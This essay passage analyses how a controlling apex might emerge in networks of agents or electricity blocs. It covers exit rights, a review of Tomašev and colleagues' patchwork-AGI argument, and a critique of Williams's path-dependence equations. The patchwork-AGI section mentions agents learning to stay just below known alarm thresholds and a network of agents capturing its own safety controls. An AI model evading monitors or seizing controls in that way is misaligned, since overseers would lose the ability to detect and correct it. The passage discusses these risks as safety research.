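The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by treaty in 1951, is an encouraging example. France, West Germany and four other countries put their coal and steel industries, which were essential for war, under a common High Authority and kept their other powers. The authority could fine members but not force them to comply. Chadefaux argues that the authority's monitoring would have given early warning if a member had begun to rearm, while still allowing Germany's economy to grow. The peace that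 followed had other causes, including the presence of American troops, so the Community's contribution is hard to measure.

### The right to leave

A right to leave makes joining less risky, because a bloc that dislikes the results can go back to running its own district. It also gives the bloc a share of power that the council can't revoke, provided the bloc keeps its own control room and the staff to run it. If the bloc gives these up to save money, it still formally has the right to leave, but leaving could cause a blackout.

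The same right can make the merger fragile. Suppose each bloc gains 1 unit a month from every other member through shared reserves, and contributes 6 units a month to the common system.

| Members | Monthly gain for each |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 |

If four blocs leave, the other six do better by leaving too. A bloc that expects this may leave early, while its neighbours still have batteries to sell. A bloc with large reserves can threaten to leave unless it gets special treatment. Blocs are also less willing to pay for shared lines that may soon be useless.

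A notice period keeps much of the benefit and removes some of the danger. Japan had to give two years' notice to leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and gave it in 1934, so the other powers had time to prepare. The electricity blocs could require several months' notice and forbid departures during a shortage. But a bloc that believes the council is about to seize its switches can't wait several months, so it also needs the right to disconnect at once if the council breaks certain basic rules.

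### An apex that nobody planned

An orchestrator that most agents depend on could become an apex by default. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues, December 2025) makes this point as part of a larger argument about the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, general intelligence may first appear in a network of narrower agents that can together do what none of them can do alone.

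Their example is a financial report, for which an orchestrator asks one agent to find market news and company filings, another to extract the figures, and a third to run code that analyses the trends. The orchestrator then combines the results. This fits the large gains that teams made on financial analysis in Kim and colleagues' experiments, although single agents could already do some of that work.

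A better orchestrator could raise the abilities of such a network suddenly. Suppose a job has five steps, and for each step some agent in the network succeeds 95% of the time while all the others fail. An orchestrator that picks the right agent 60% of the time completes the job with probability

(0.6 × 0.95)⁵ ≈ 0.06

If a new orchestrator picks correctly 95% of the time, the probability rises to

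(0.95 × 0.95)⁵ ≈ 0.60

No individual agent has improved, so testing agents individually would miss the change. Tomašev and colleagues add that a patchwork might form even without an orchestrator if agents can find each other and buy the skills they lack.

There may be no clear moment of arrival, so the researchers suggest tracking trends in the network's abilities and clusters, such as how often new combinations of agents can do something new. A sudden jump in problem-solving would be more worrying if the group was also accumulating resources. These trends are hard to measure because agents can copy themselves, disappear and create sub-agents. Agents may also learn to stay just below any alarm threshold they know about, so the researchers want to keep some thresholds secret.

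One objection is that single models may become general before any patchwork does. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours about half the time. This makes an earlier figure from Tomašev and colleagues out of date: that most models could not complete software tasks that take people more than about three hours. Specialists could still be cheaper for most jobs, but people would then use the network to save money, and general intelligence would have appeared first in a single model.

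The definition can also be too broad. A network that can call on people for whatever it lacks can already do almost anything, as an ordinary company can. Tomašev and colleagues accept that this could make the idea trivial, so they say a network of agents and people meets the definition only in a weaker sense, and only if the people do narrow tasks while the agents set the goals and coordinate the work.

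General ability doesn't create an apex either. Together, a city's businesses can do nearly any job, but they have no common goal and nobody whose decisions bind them all. The proposed signs would be more reliable for detecting an able network than for detecting one that had begun to act as a single agent. Observers could check for a single agent by testing whether a goal assigned to the whole network predicts its behaviour, as Jørgensen and colleagues did with their simulated countries.

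The safeguards could themselves concentrate power. Tomašev and colleagues want firewalls between groups of agents, limits on computing power that take effect when abilities jump, and an emergency way to disable self-modification tools. Somebody has to operate these controls, and whoever can halt any agent in the network is already close to being at the top of it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the patchwork of agents itself, might capture the controls.

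### Does the first arrangement decide all later ones?

The order in which forms of organisation appear would matter a great deal if an unplanned apex could never be undone. Williams (2025), in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, argues that the order does matter. He expects lasting hierarchy and competition if centralised general intelligence comes first, and lasting cooperation if decentralised collective intelligence does. He thinks neither can turn into the other past a certain threshold, so he wants governments to delay the centralised kind and fund the decentralised kind.

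His argument is that early leaders gather computing power, data and connections, which help them gather more. This is plausible, and it resembles the well-known claim that typists still use the QWERTY keyboard because it was established first. But his equations don't support the stronger conclusion. One describes the share *x* of agents that cooperate:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*P*_C − *P*_D)

*P*_C is the payoff from cooperating and *P*_D the payoff from competing. If both are fixed and *P*_C is higher, cooperation spreads to everyone whether 1% or 99% of agents cooperate at the start, though it takes longer from 1%.

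The order matters only if the payoffs depend on how many agents cooperate. Suppose *P*_C − *P*_D = *x* − 0.4, where *x* is the share of agents that cooperate. Cooperation then dies out if fewer than 40% of agents cooperate at first, and takes over if more do. Even a collapse can be reversed, because a subsidy of 0.2 for each cooperator lowers the threshold to 20%, and a subsidy of 0.5 removes it.

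In another of Williams's equations, the chance that a new agent joins the centralised network equals that network's share of all connections. He concludes that a large enough lead ends in monopoly. But if each newcomer adds one connection, a network that starts with 60% of the connections will still have 60% on average later. Early luck has a lasting effect, but no lead is large enough to produce a monopoly. That would require a stronger pull towards the larger network, for example if the chance of joining each network were proportional to the square of its share. The first newcomer would then join the larger network with probability 36/(36 + 16), or about 69%, and that network's lead would tend to grow.

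Williams mostly asserts the link between central control and competition, with little argument. A single apex could instead favour cooperative agents, and a decentralised society could select selfish ones, as Hendrycks fears. Williams compares the development of intelligence to phase transitions in physics but never specifies the function that would determine when one happens. He proposes to test his hypothesis with simulations, historical cases and data on real networks, but reports no results. These problems don't undermine the more modest claim that an arrangement becomes harder to change as others come to depend on it.

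### Which steps can be undone

How hard a step is to undo depends on the design and on how much the members have already given up. The ratings below are judgements based on the electricity region, not measurements.

| Step towards an apex | Centralised | Hierarchical | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top gives advice | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Its decisions bind the members | Easy while the owner controls it | Easy while the owner controls it | Moderate, since a bloc can leave but changing the rules takes 7 votes |
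| It operates the switches | Hard | Moderate if managers can still operate them | Easy if each bloc can disconnect the council |
| The old control rooms close | Very hard | Hard, though managers can run districts for a while | Hard, though blocs have more reason to keep theirs |
| It chooses its own successor | Nearly impossible | Nearly impossible | Hard, unless blocs still choose their own heads |

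The federated design is the easiest to reverse and the centralised design the hardest. If a federation fails, ten working blocs remain, each with authority to act. If a hierarchy loses its top, ten managers can still balance their districts, but somebody has to give them new authority. If a centralised design loses its top, only 1,000 separate workers remain, and somebody has to rebuild the whole system of coordination.

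The order is different at the beginning. One owner can switch off an experimental apex in an afternoon, as Cursor did with several arrangements of its coding agents, while a federation of ten blocs may need months to renegotiate its treaty. Centralised and hierarchical experiments are therefore safe to try, but only while the owner keeps the old system running.

Being able to return to the old system can be worth a lot. Suppose a new apex has an 80% chance of benefiting the region by 10 units a year and a 20% chance of harming it by 30. Over ten years, an irreversible change is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 units on average. If the region can tell after one year whether the apex is helping or harming, and can return to the old system if it is harming, the change is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74 units. Even if keeping the old control rooms ready used up 5 units a year for the whole decade,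 the reversible change would still be worth more, at 24 units.
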